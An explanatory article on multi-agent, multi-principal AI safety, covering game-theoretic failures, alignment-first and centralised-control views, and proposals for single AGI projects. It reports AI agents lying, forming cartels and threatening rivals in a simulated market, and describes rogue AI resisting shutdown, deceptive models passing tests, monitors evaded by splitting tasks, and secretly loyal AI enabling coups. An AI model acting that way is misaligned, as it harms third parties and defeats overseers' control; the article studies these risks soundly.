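# Multi-agent, multi-principal AI safety

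## Agents, principals and the ways they can be matched

Multi-agent, multi-principal AI safety is the study of how to prevent harm from groups of interacting AI agents that different people and organisations build, own and instruct. It draws on computer science, game theory and economics, and overlaps with AI alignment, the older effort to make a single AI system do what the people responsible for it intend. The research agenda gained institutional backing in June 2026, when Schmidt Sciences issued a call for proposals titled *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*.

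Two AI assistants serving different users can leave both users worse off, even if neither assistant malfunctions or disobeys. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that an assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. Suppose Dana and Omar both want to eat out on Friday, neither has chosen a place, and each restaurant in their small town has one table left. Each tells their own assistant to get the best table it can, and both assistants start to reserve as many tables as they can. Each assistant ends up with about half the tables, quite possibly without the one its user would have picked, and leaves its user with a string of cancellation fees to pay. If both assistants had waited for their users to choose and then booked one table each, Dana and Omar would probably both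 have eaten where they liked and paid no fees.

### The parties

An *agent* is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal on someone's behalf. Hammond and colleagues tend to reserve the word for systems with considerable autonomy, though they admit that the line between agents and ordinary AI software is not always clear. A program that books a restaurant table and pays the deposit is an agent, but a chatbot that only recommends the restaurant hardly counts as one. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, so Dana is the principal of her assistant. "Owner" can be used as a synonym when one party both deploys and instructs the agent.

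An agent's principal can be someone other than the person it is talking to. Developers have mostly built assistants that talk with one person and help that same person. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that this leaves a gap in how researchers train and measure agents. A procurement agent negotiating with a vendor has to stay loyal to its own company, even when that makes it less helpful to the vendor.

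An *overseer* is anyone who can watch, correct or stop an agent. This is often the principal, but the firm that runs Dana's assistant can also suspend it without asking her, so the firm oversees an agent that works for Dana. An agent is *corrigible* if it is willing to wait for and accept human correction or shutdown. *Third parties* are people who are affected by a dealing between agents but are not the principal of any of them, such as a couple who can't find a table on Friday because two assistants are holding every one in town.

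*Alignment* is the most ambiguous of these terms. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long survey of technical research that might lower the risk of human extinction, describes it as the problem of ensuring that an AI system behaves well by the values of another entity, which could be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. The meaning therefore depends on which entity is chosen. An assistant might be aligned with Dana, with the firm that runs it, or with the town's diners at large, and on Friday night these could call for different behaviour. *Single-agent alignment* is work on making one AI system do what its principal or overseer intends. With several systems and several people, the term becomes more ambiguous, since an "aligned" group could be one in which each agent serves its own principal, or one that collectively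 serves everybody. Because of this ambiguity, Critch and Krueger organised their survey around *delegation* instead.

### Four arrangements

"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" classifies delegation by the number of human stakeholders and the number of AI systems. An institution can count as one stakeholder if it is united and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. According to the paper, it is an open question when an institution meets this condition.

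A single human may delegate to a single AI system, as when someone asks an assistant to sort out a phone bill. The person needs to understand roughly what the system will do, tell it what they want, and be able to take back control if the instructions go wrong. Critch and Krueger compare the person to a chief executive who has to know what a new employee can do and explain the job to him, and who should also be able to revoke his building pass. They call alignment between one human and one AI the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society.

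**One human, many AIs.** A shopkeeper runs one agent for stock, another for prices and a third for customers' emails. (Critch and Krueger count systems as separate when a lot of information flows within each and comparatively little between them.) Even if each agent does its own job, she also has to ask whether the group does what she wants. A shutdown procedure that is safe for each agent may be unsafe for all of them at once, just as a hospital can spare one doctor for a sick day but not all of them. A partial shutdown can also be dangerous, because the agents still running may depend on those that have stopped, as a pilot taking off depends on air traffic controllers.

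**Many humans, one AI.** When a family shares one assistant that sets the heating, somebody must decide whose wishes count when they differ, and the assistant may have to arbitrate. Software is only starting to support this arrangement. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) contrasts a message format that puts several people's words into the single "user" slot with one that gives each person a slot. Somebody must also decide who can override the system. Critch and Krueger suggest that some systems might require full consensus for a shutdown, while others might let any stakeholder order one. Requiring consensus lets one holdout keep a faulty system running, while the unilateral rule lets one nervous member take a working system away from everyone else.

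**Many humans, many AIs.** *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), which proposes a protocol for coordinating agents that answer to different people, describes two engineers, Alice and Bob, who each have a coding agent. Alice's agent sets out to fix a bug in the login code while Bob's agent decides to tidy up the same files. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither engineer has authority over the other's agent. The edits may conflict visibly, one agent may silently overwrite the other's work, or, worst of all, the changes may merge into code that looks plausible but is incoherent. This arrangement adds the question of who decides when nobody has authority over everyone involved. It also makes inspection harder, because Bob may have good reason to keep the workings of his agent private even when Alice has good reason to want to know them.

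Cases move from one arrangement to another. Critch and Krueger's "multiplicity thesis" is that soon after one person can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, other people will want some control over it, its makers will have reasons to sell copies, and rival groups will have reasons to reproduce it. Makers who began as a single stakeholder may also come to disagree about what to do with it. The thesis is about incentives and does not address how well people would cope with the result.

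### Many agents and many principals

A company that runs a thousand agents has a multi-agent system with one principal. Even if the system is very complicated, someone at the company can in principle find out that two agents are working against each other and make a decision that binds both. Qian and colleagues distinguish single-principal from multi-principal systems by how people can resolve such conflicts. With a single principal, people can always escalate a disagreement and settle it by fiat, whereas several independent principals need mutual agreement, a rule they adopted beforehand, or an arbiter they all accept. A company can also give all its own agents the same safety policy, but it cannot assume that another principal's agent follows that policy or reports its situation honestly. After an accident involving agents from several organisations, each organisation holds some of the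 records and will want to check for itself what happened.

Much confusion in this field comes from failing to separate the number of agents from the number of principals, and different uses of the word "principal" add to it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) reasonably borrows the term from economics for an AI system that splits a task into parts and hands them to sub-agents. But such a system can contain a principal and any number of agents while serving exactly one human owner, so it is not multi-principal in the sense used here.

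Even once the terms are defined, counting principals takes some judgement, because the count depends on whether anyone has authority over all the agents involved and could realistically use it, not on the number of people. Alice and Bob, in the example above, are on the same software team. If they have a manager who can tell both of them what to do with their agents, the case looks much more like one principal with an untidy chain of command. If they are volunteers on an open-source project, or work for two firms that share some code, there may be no such manager.

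The distinction also limits what any piece of evidence can show. A study of one firm's team of coding agents may show a lot about how errors spread between agents but very little about bargaining between agents whose owners want different things. According to Schmidt Sciences, most current cases are still teams run by a single principal, and systems with many owners are only beginning to appear. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) describes these systems in ordinary settings, where people's agents interact with other people's agents over a shared codebase, calendar or budget.

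### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory helps explain why two obedient assistants can fail the two people they serve. Its best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma, goes back to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play such a game a hundred times in a row. The story about prison sentences came from Albert Tucker, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists.

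Booking restaurant tables can illustrate the prisoner's dilemma as well as the usual prison story. Each assistant can *wait* until its user has chosen and then book one table, or *grab* every table it can get now and leave the choice until later. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a party overall, and each assistant here treats its user's payoff as its own. Each cell lists Dana's payoff first and Omar's second.

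| | Omar's assistant waits | Omar's assistant grabs |
|---|---|---|
| **Dana's assistant waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Dana's assistant grabs** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both assistants wait, Dana and Omar both eat well (3 each). If only Dana's assistant grabs tables, she can choose any restaurant until Friday evening, which is worth more to her than the fees (5), and Omar finds every restaurant full (0). If both assistants grab tables, each person gets half of them and pays fees (1 each).

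A *best response* is the choice that gives a party its highest payoff, given what the other party does. If Omar's assistant waits, Dana's assistant gets her 3 by waiting and 5 by grabbing. If Omar's assistant grabs, Dana's assistant gets her 0 by waiting and 1 by grabbing. Grabbing is therefore its best response either way. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning holds for Omar's assistant, and both grab. Game theorists call waiting "cooperating" and grabbing "defecting", whatever the actions actually are.

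The outcome in which both assistants grab is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. An assistant that switched to waiting would take its user from 1 to 0. Both users would be better off if both assistants waited, but that is not an equilibrium, because either assistant could move its user from 3 to 5 by grabbing. Communication does not necessarily help, because each assistant can promise to wait, then get more for its user by grabbing once the other believes the promise.

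*Welfare* means the average payoff of the parties under consideration. For the two principals it is 3 when both assistants wait, 2.5 when one grabs and 1 when both do. Welfare depends on whose payoffs are averaged. If the assistants' developer had scored them on the number of tables they hold, the agents' average payoff could be high when both grab, even though the principals' average is then at its lowest. Delegation games, formal models in which principals hand their moves over to agents, treat the two averages separately.

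Now suppose that Dana and Omar are salespeople with clients to entertain, and that their employer owns both assistants. The employer cares about the total, which is 6 if both assistants wait, 5 if one grabs and 2 if both grab, so it tells both to wait. As long as they obey, the dilemma is gone, even though the agents, their options and the numbers in the table are the same and only the number of principals has changed.

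The result depends on the assistants choosing once, separately, and without a way to make a binding agreement. It also depends on the payoffs including everything that Dana and Omar care about. If Dana would be ashamed to leave Omar without dinner, the 5 in the table is too high, and a good assistant would know that. Repeated interactions, enforceable contracts or a large restaurant deposit could each change the game.

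In other interactions, agents have to choose between equilibria that their principals rank differently. In an example from Hughes, Keeling, Dafoe and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Rita and Robert want to eat together, but she prefers Japanese food and he prefers Italian, and the town may have only one restaurant of each kind. Eating sushi together and eating pizza together are then both equilibria, because neither of them would gain by going elsewhere alone. The assistant that books first and won't change the booking secures its own user's preference. If Rita's assistant does this, Robert may come to trust her less, and it may not be obvious to either of them that the software is to blame.

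Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways such encounters go wrong. *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals are compatible, as when two self-driving cars that both want to avoid a crash swerve into each other's path. *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate by agents whose goals differ. It covers any outcome that could have been better for one party without being worse for another, so Dana's and Omar's half-shares of the town count as conflict even if nobody argues. *Collusion* is cooperation that harms others or defeats a rule meant to keep the agents from working together, as when two restaurants' pricing agents learn to keep dinner prices high.

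### Three views

Researchers disagree about where to start in making multi-agent systems safe. Some would first make each AI system reliably do what its overseer intends, then address how the systems interact. Another approach is centralised control, which would give one party authority over all the interacting agents. A third approach, behind the 2026 funding call, is to make the whole population of agents and owners safe. Under this approach, solutions for agents with many owners must not assume that a single overseer controls them all.

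## The case for aligning each system with its overseer first

People who would start with the individual AI system usually mean something fairly modest by aligning it. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI system aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. He called this property *intent alignment* in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021).

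The definition covers motives, not knowledge or skill. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when she prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because it was trying to get her what she wanted. Learning more about her tastes would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant would also try to find out what she wants, weighing how much the choice matters against how annoying it would be to ask. He admits that the definition is very imprecise, and that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying".

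By this standard, Dana's assistant could fill half the town's restaurants with her bookings and still be aligned, if it failed to foresee that Omar's would do the same. Christiano chose the narrow definition partly because he thought a broader one would include problems that are much less urgent and need different techniques. His examples of such problems were moral and psychological errors by one AI system, so his essay isn't a direct argument for putting off the problems of groups. But people who would start by aligning each system divide the work in a similar way, beginning with what the system is trying to do.

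### How Google DeepMind sorts the risks

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) from causing harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. It covers systems that would match the top one per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The paper groups risks by cause, so that problems in the same group have similar remedies.

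| Area | What happens | Main driver | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile user | Central |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | A hostile AI system | Central |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without realising it | A complicated world | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
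| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, with no single agent at fault | Incentives and culture | Out of scope |

"Knowingly" has a broad meaning here. A harm counts as misalignment if it happened for a reason the system could in principle have predicted, even if the system couldn't put that reason into words. A model that has learned to flatter its users is therefore misaligned, but one that jokes about death to someone it doesn't know is at a funeral has made a mistake.

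The standard has also changed from the operator's intent to the developer's. Christiano asks whether an assistant is trying to do what Dana wants, while Shah and colleagues ask whether it causes harm that its developer didn't intend. If Dana deliberately uses the assistant to do harm, it can be perfectly aligned with her in Christiano's sense, but Shah and colleagues would classify what happened as misuse.

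Most problems in multi-principal safety fall under structural risk. Shah and colleagues define this as harm from interactions that nobody could have prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls. The rush for restaurant tables is an example, because if only Dana's assistant learned to wait, Omar's would still take every table. Shah and colleagues say that most failures in what Critch and Krueger call the many-humans, many-AIs arrangement would also be structural risks.

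Later in the paper, Shah and colleagues add that the causes of structural risk build up over a long time, which in principle leaves plenty of time to counteract them. Their examples are mostly slow social changes, such as AI systems gradually taking over political and economic responsibilities, or everyone consulting the same assistant about moral choices. But two assistants can book up a town's restaurants in minutes. If both foresaw the result and booked anyway, as their users had asked, the harm fits the paper's first account of structural risk but not this later one, and it isn't a mistake either. Shah and colleagues warn that their four areas overlap and leave gaps, but this gap is awkward because it includes cases where fast agents with different owners interact.

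Shah and colleagues leave out structural risks because the category is large and each risk in it may need its own remedy, not because they think the risks are small. The remedy is often a new norm or institution that an AI developer can't supply alone, and people may disagree politically about what would count as a solution. The researchers still expect alignment research to help indirectly. If developers can train a model to follow a loosely worded standard, regulators can write rules that way. For example, a rule against booking more tables than a diner is likely to need would be little use if nobody could get an assistant to follow it in spirit.

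### Why alignment might have to come first

Rules and reputations only restrain agents that can't get around them. Suppose the town's restaurants agree to one booking per diner. An assistant trying to serve Dana, and knowing she wouldn't want to commit fraud, will comply, but one that has come to value holding tables for its own sake might book under a dozen false names. A misaligned agent that was capable enough could defeat any institution people built around it, so aligning the individual agents looks like a precondition for everything else.

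In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says an AI system has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for instance by resisting shutdown, misrepresenting its abilities or helping other AI systems do these things. Giving AI systems responsibility makes this easier. A system that does most of a laboratory's security work, for example, is well placed to sabotage it. Carlsmith also doubts that rival AI systems would keep humans safe by holding one another in check. Humans became the dominant species without any single group ruling the world or coordinating a takeover. Rogue AI systems could likewise fight and trade among themselves while people lost all their power.

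This argument is persuasive for very capable agents, but less so for weaker ones. Shah and colleagues also plan a second line of defence, which treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits the damage it can do if alignment fails. Carlsmith expects that limiting a superintelligence's options will probably help too. Shah and colleagues have a good reason to want more than such restraints, because they hope to use aligned systems to align their successors, and a model that is merely contained may not try its best at that. But showing that alignment is necessary doesn't show that it has to come first, since researchers can work on alignment and restraints at the same time.

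A more hopeful argument is that aligned agents would help their principals deal with the problems that remain. What Carlsmith most wants from advanced AI is safe help with the transition to a world that contains it. This includes better governance and coordination, and protection against less careful developers. On a smaller scale, Dana's assistant might warn her that half the town has assistants too, and suggest that they all agree to book one table each. This fits Christiano's definition well, since an assistant that is trying to do what Dana wants has a reason to tell her about outcomes she would hate. (Christiano made a similar argument to Andrew Critch in 2021, when they debated whether alignment research was the best use of effort.)

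But besides good motives, the assistant would need skill at forecasting and negotiation, which Christiano's definition deliberately leaves out. It would also need a way to make agreements binding, since foreseeing the rush doesn't change the best response in the prisoner's dilemma. In a post alternatively titled *Mo' Agents, Mo' Problems*, Akbir Khan and Robert Kirk write that to shape other agents' behaviour, a developer has to know which cooperative outcome to aim for, which they think is very hard in complex systems, and has to believe that the other agents are moving towards it.

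Some failures that look collective may come from poor judgement in the individual agents, which better training could correct. William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, who mostly argues for more attention to groups, gives the clearest example in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026). In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Anthropic's Claude often lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic blamed some business-specific training, along with training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

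That is good evidence for the alignment-first view, because Anthropic could stop the cartels by changing how it trained its own model. It didn't need a competition authority or an agreement among the agents' owners. A cartel between two sellers also wouldn't count as structural under Shah and colleagues' first definition, because it ends as soon as one of them refuses to take part.

The example also has limits. Some of the training that Anthropic removed was there to stop other agents from exploiting Claude, and Anderson thinks developers are still far from knowing how to make agents that resist exploitation without starting needless conflicts. The bad behaviour appeared in a simulated market with several agents, and a test of a single agent could easily have missed it. Better judgement also may not help when each agent is already doing the sensible thing for its own user, as in the prisoner's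 dilemma. Experiments are needed to find out whether better models coordinate better.

The last argument is that a developer can in principle assess whether a model is misaligned on any given input by examining the model alone. Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to two sources, both of which are properties of the model. In *specification gaming*, flawed training data or rewards encourage behaviour that the designers didn't want. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a model learns an unintended goal that fits its training but leads to unwanted behaviour in new situations. To assess misuse, mistakes and structural risks, someone has to look at how and where people use the model.

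A developer can repeatedly test and fix a model before anyone outside the company depends on it, but nobody can do this with a population of agents that will exist only once thousands of people have released their own, and that will have changed by the following week. Testing before release matters most for severe harms, because repairs made after a disaster come too late.

But the qualification "on any given input" matters, because an agent's inputs include other agents. Khan and Kirk point out that testers would have to search through combinations of situations and other agents' behaviour, a much larger space than situations alone. Automated searches for hard cases also tend to produce completely hostile opponents, while many real agents will be partly cooperative. A deceptively aligned model, which is Shah and colleagues' greatest worry, could behave well during the tests. And developers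 can test small populations, as Vending Bench Arena shows. The difference is one of degree, but it is large and gives a developer good reason to concentrate on the model it controls.

### Methods built for one model

In *amplified oversight*, AI systems help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. Shah and colleagues give the example of two copies of a model that show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. Although this involves two AI systems, there is only one standard of good work. If Alice and Bob want different things from the code they share, finding more flaws in it won't settle which of them the judge should side with.

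*Robust training* searches for situations in which the model behaves badly and adds them to its training, so it has the problem Khan and Kirk describe. The second line of defence includes access control, which limits what a model can do, and monitoring, in which a system that uses few resources checks the model's work and passes anything suspicious to one that uses more. Monitoring is practical when the overseer can see everything the agents do, but Alice's company may have no right to read the records of an agent that belongs to Bob's. According to Anderson, monitors that look at one agent at a time also fail when someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking parts and gives them to different agents.

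Interpretability researchers try to infer a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Khan and Kirk say that these researchers usually begin with a decision they already want to explain, such as why a model thinks a picture shows a hot dog. With several agents, researchers would first have to notice that the agents had started to communicate in a new way, and then interpret the messages with access to only one side of the conversation.

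Some methods are simpler when a system has only one user. For example, Shah and colleagues suggest training a system to check with its user before it does anything important and irreversible. This works well for Dana's own bookings, but it is harder to apply when family members share an assistant and disagree.

### What laboratories test

AI laboratories' safety documents mostly assess one model at a time. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues described it in 2025, the company evaluates whether a model can cause severe harm and, if so, adds security and deployment measures. Anthropic publishes a system card with its releases, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already judged to pose very low alignment risk,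 and reports no new concerning alignment properties.

The cards do have a heading for "agentic safety". In Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, it covers malicious use of coding and computer-use agents, influence operations that an agent runs by itself, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. It covers similar ground in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's alignment assessment for Claude Opus 4.6 included reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended), the ability to sabotage work, and whether the model could tell it was being tested. These tests are useful, but they are mainly about what one model does when a person or text leads it astray, or when its own aims are bad.

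Anderson wrote in August 2026 that Vending Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in any system card, apart from some basic tests of multi-agent capability in Opus 5's. Anthropic's risk report of that month acknowledges that a model might become misaligned only in certain contexts. Anderson finds the report generally thoughtful, but thinks it underestimates the chance that one such context could affect a very large number of agents at once. Even this problem is easier for a laboratory to handle than misalignment in agents that other companies' customers bring to the same market, because the laboratory can retrain only its own model.

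### What alignment would leave undone

Few people who hold this view think aligning individual systems would be enough. Christiano said on the AXRP podcast that he mostly thinks about alignment, but that AI could go badly in other ways. Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work they describe, and warn that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a careless rival races ahead. They also assume that dangerous capabilities will appear in leading models from a few central developers. If such capabilities came instead from combining many components, each easy to copy, safeguards on any one component wouldn't block access to them.

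Carlsmith says solving the alignment problem, as he defines it, is "very far from" enough. Someone might build a safe superintelligence and still be too late, because a rogue system had already escaped or more reckless developers held most of the power. His definition also allows for a totalitarian government that has safe access to superintelligence and uses it badly.

Alignment may make some of the remaining problems worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that aligned AGI would carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think many current alignment methods plausibly increase this risk, though such methods could in principle avoid doing so. They conclude that good governance seems essential.

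The disagreement with people who would study whole populations of agents is therefore mostly about how to divide the effort, what to do first, and how much harm aligned agents would still cause. Having little time would make the choice harder. Shah and colleagues think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer methods that developers can quickly add to existing training. If it does, there may also be very little time after alignment succeeds to build the institutions that agents belonging to different owners would need.

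## The case for one authority over all the agents

Dana and Omar's employer could end the rush for restaurant tables by telling both assistants to wait. The employer would need only the authority to instruct both assistants and a reason to care about both dinners, not better-aligned assistants or a contract between the diners. Supporters of centralised control would apply the same remedy to larger groups of agents, though they disagree about how large those groups should be.

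### Three scales of control

At the smallest scale, one deployer directs its own agents, as Dana and Omar's employer does. Hardly anyone objects to this, but it does little about the harm that can arise when those agents deal with another company's. The June 2026 funding call also excludes solutions that assume a single overseer where agents have many owners.

One platform or regulator could instead have authority over everyone's agents. If every assistant in town had to book restaurants through the same website, the website could limit each diner to one table. The assistants would still have owners with different tastes, but the same rule would apply to all of them.

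Two initiatives from September 2026 point in this direction, although they concern AI models and their developers more than dealings between agents. OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and is based on the authority that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States. In the same month, 22 political leaders asked United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards for the most advanced AI and help verify that developers meet them. Their statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

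At the largest scale, one project would build the most advanced AI, or one authority would govern it for the whole world. If everyone depended on the one project's models, it could set the terms of use, which would give it much of a platform's power over how different users' agents treat one another, though a monopoly on building AI wouldn't settle that by itself.

### Costs that separate owners ignore

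The argument at all three scales is that a single decision-maker bears the losses that separate owners would impose on each other. In the prisoner's dilemma over restaurant tables, if Dana's assistant grabs while Omar's waits, Dana gains 2 points and Omar loses 3. An assistant that serves only Dana ignores Omar's loss, but Dana and Omar's employer counts it.

When AI developers race, they impose *externalities* on each other, which are harms that fall on someone outside the decision. A developer that stops to test a model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, even if both would prefer a slower pace. A sole developer could stop to test without that risk. An authority over all the agents could also forbid dealings that suit both owners but harm third parties, such as price-fixing between two restaurants' agents. In an emergency, it could stop every agent at once, or in whatever order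 was safest, without waiting for hundreds of owners to agree.

The weak point in this argument is the word "bears". The employer told both assistants to wait because it cared about the total, but having authority doesn't by itself make an employer care. If it had booked every table in town for its sales team, the other diners would have been worse off than before. Giving an authority wider control lets it prevent more harm, but it will only want to if it cares about the people affected or has to answer to them.

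### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument at the scale of the whole world. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". A singleton can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful superintelligent machine.

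For Bostrom, the main attraction of a good singleton is that it could solve coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. It could prevent arms races, which are costly even when they don't end in war, and a race to colonise space that would use up resources everyone might have shared. Bostrom also worries about evolution, because competition between many agents favours whatever traits help them spread, and he sees no firm reason to expect those traits to be good. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

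Agents under a single authority can still have different goals. Bostrom compares a singleton to a liberal democratic state, which contains many independent people with their own goals. A superintelligent singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. He had written in a 1998 online message that a singleton could contain many independent minds, and that the idea had more to do with avoiding global waste.

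His definition includes cases that aren't centralised control in the ordinary sense. A moral code that tells its followers to favour one another would count if everyone adopted it and it coordinated their behaviour closely enough, even though nobody would be in charge of it. So even if the world needs a singleton to solve its coordination problems, that doesn't mean one party must have authority over all the agents.

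Bostrom thought in 2005 that intelligent life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands to states to international institutions. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on the alternative, "multipolar" outcomes in which several powers have superintelligent systems. Software is easy to copy, so the population of AI workers could grow very quickly. He suggests that a multipolar world might not last, because a later technological leap could give one power a decisive lead, or the powers might unite by treaty to avoid wars and arms races. If he is right, a world with many independent owners may be temporary, and it matters a great deal whether it ends through one power's dominance or by agreement.

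### Proposals for one AI project

Recent proposals for a single AI project have very different aims. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (discussed by Rebecca Gibbons in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, War on the Rocks). The programme is meant to win a race between countries, so the argument from shared costs supports it only within the United States. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for public ownership because he sees AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs can't be trusted with.

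The philosopher William MacAskill sets out a more detailed plan in *An international project to develop AGI*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He bases the plan on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global communications satellite network. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and other countries could join. Members would need the project's approval to train any AI model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations, a threshold the project could change.

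MacAskill wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly on developing AGI. This would let it slow down while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, when he thinks even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable. It could also ban particularly dangerous uses and more easily protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy the model. These benefits follow from the general argument for having one decision-maker. MacAskill also wants to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, which a purely American project wouldn't do.

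Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson doubt that merging would help so much. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), they agree that one project would probably reduce racing between Western companies. But teams inside it might still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies too. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals have reasons to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research.

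The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. The United States might gain a longer lead and more time to pause by pooling its computing power. But China might respond by pooling its own, and politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China could find a pause hard to defend. Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure about the effect on security. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government, but it would be a more tempting target. Their best guess is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power. They are much more confident that a good version of either arrangement would be better than a bad version of the other.

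There may also be ways to end a race between developers without merging them. *AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues) presents its recommendation as a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes the controls behind the deal. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would register with the government and accept inspections, and eventually either country could stop the chips from running at any time. This would centralise control over computing power, but in two governments rather than one, and it would leave many developers in place.

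### Who would control the controller?

With a single project, fewer people could expose or resist abuse. Hadshar and Davidson point out that competitors have the expertise to spot wrongdoing and a reason to report it. Competition also gives projects a reason to sell their best systems, which a monopoly could keep for itself. Because a government has limited attention, it would probably work more closely with one project than with several, leaving fewer independent centres of power.

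At worst, a small group could use the project to seize a country. People who attempt coups have usually depended on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI systems could replace many of these people. A leader might openly make the systems loyal to himself, or someone might build in a *secret loyalty*, so that a system appeared to serve the public while working for one person. A single project would leave fewer outside experts able to find a secret loyalty.

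This objection barely applies to a shopkeeper who directs three agents, because her customers can go elsewhere and she is still subject to the law. It is stronger against a platform that every agent must use, and strongest against a project with no comparable rivals.

Supporters can reply that power may concentrate anyway. Larsen and Dean's group, who don't propose a single project, warn that if the current race produced aligned superintelligence, a tiny group or even one person might control all of it for some months. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if the first AGI project could grow into a world government, it would be better for a coalition of democratic governments to lead the project. A private company would by default align its systems to its chief executive or its own governance structure, neither of which has ever had to govern a society. Bostrom argues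 that a singleton set up before anyone has a decisive lead might share the benefits more equally than one created by the winner.

These replies are strong if some monopoly is coming, but Hadshar and Davidson don't think one is inevitable. If revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, the market could support at least two developers. Governments could also make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of somewhat weaker ones. The technologist Ramez Naam favours spreading AI widely, and in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) he hopes people will use their AI systems to check each other's. He says he would reconsider if he believed a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction.

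### All the eggs in one basket

Even an authority with good intentions can make a terrible mistake. A country that adopts a ruinous economic system may lose people to its neighbours, fall behind them, or copy what works there. Bostrom warns that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to correct it in these ways, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. He suggests a good singleton could guard against this by keeping a variety of societies within it.

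But several projects provide a backup only if the others can contain the one that fails. Suppose five independent projects each have a 5 per cent chance of producing a catastrophically dangerous AI system. If one such system is enough to cause disaster, the chance of disaster is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single project. If disaster strikes only when all five fail, the chance is 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about one in three million.

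Real projects would copy each other's methods and mistakes, so their failures wouldn't be independent, and racing could raise the 5 per cent. The calculation still helps to explain why people who agree about the risks can disagree about centralisation. Someone mostly worried about tyranny will see other projects as protection, because free countries can resist a tyrant, while someone mostly worried about a model helping to make a pandemic will see each extra project as another chance for that to happen.

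### Can a constitution limit the authority?

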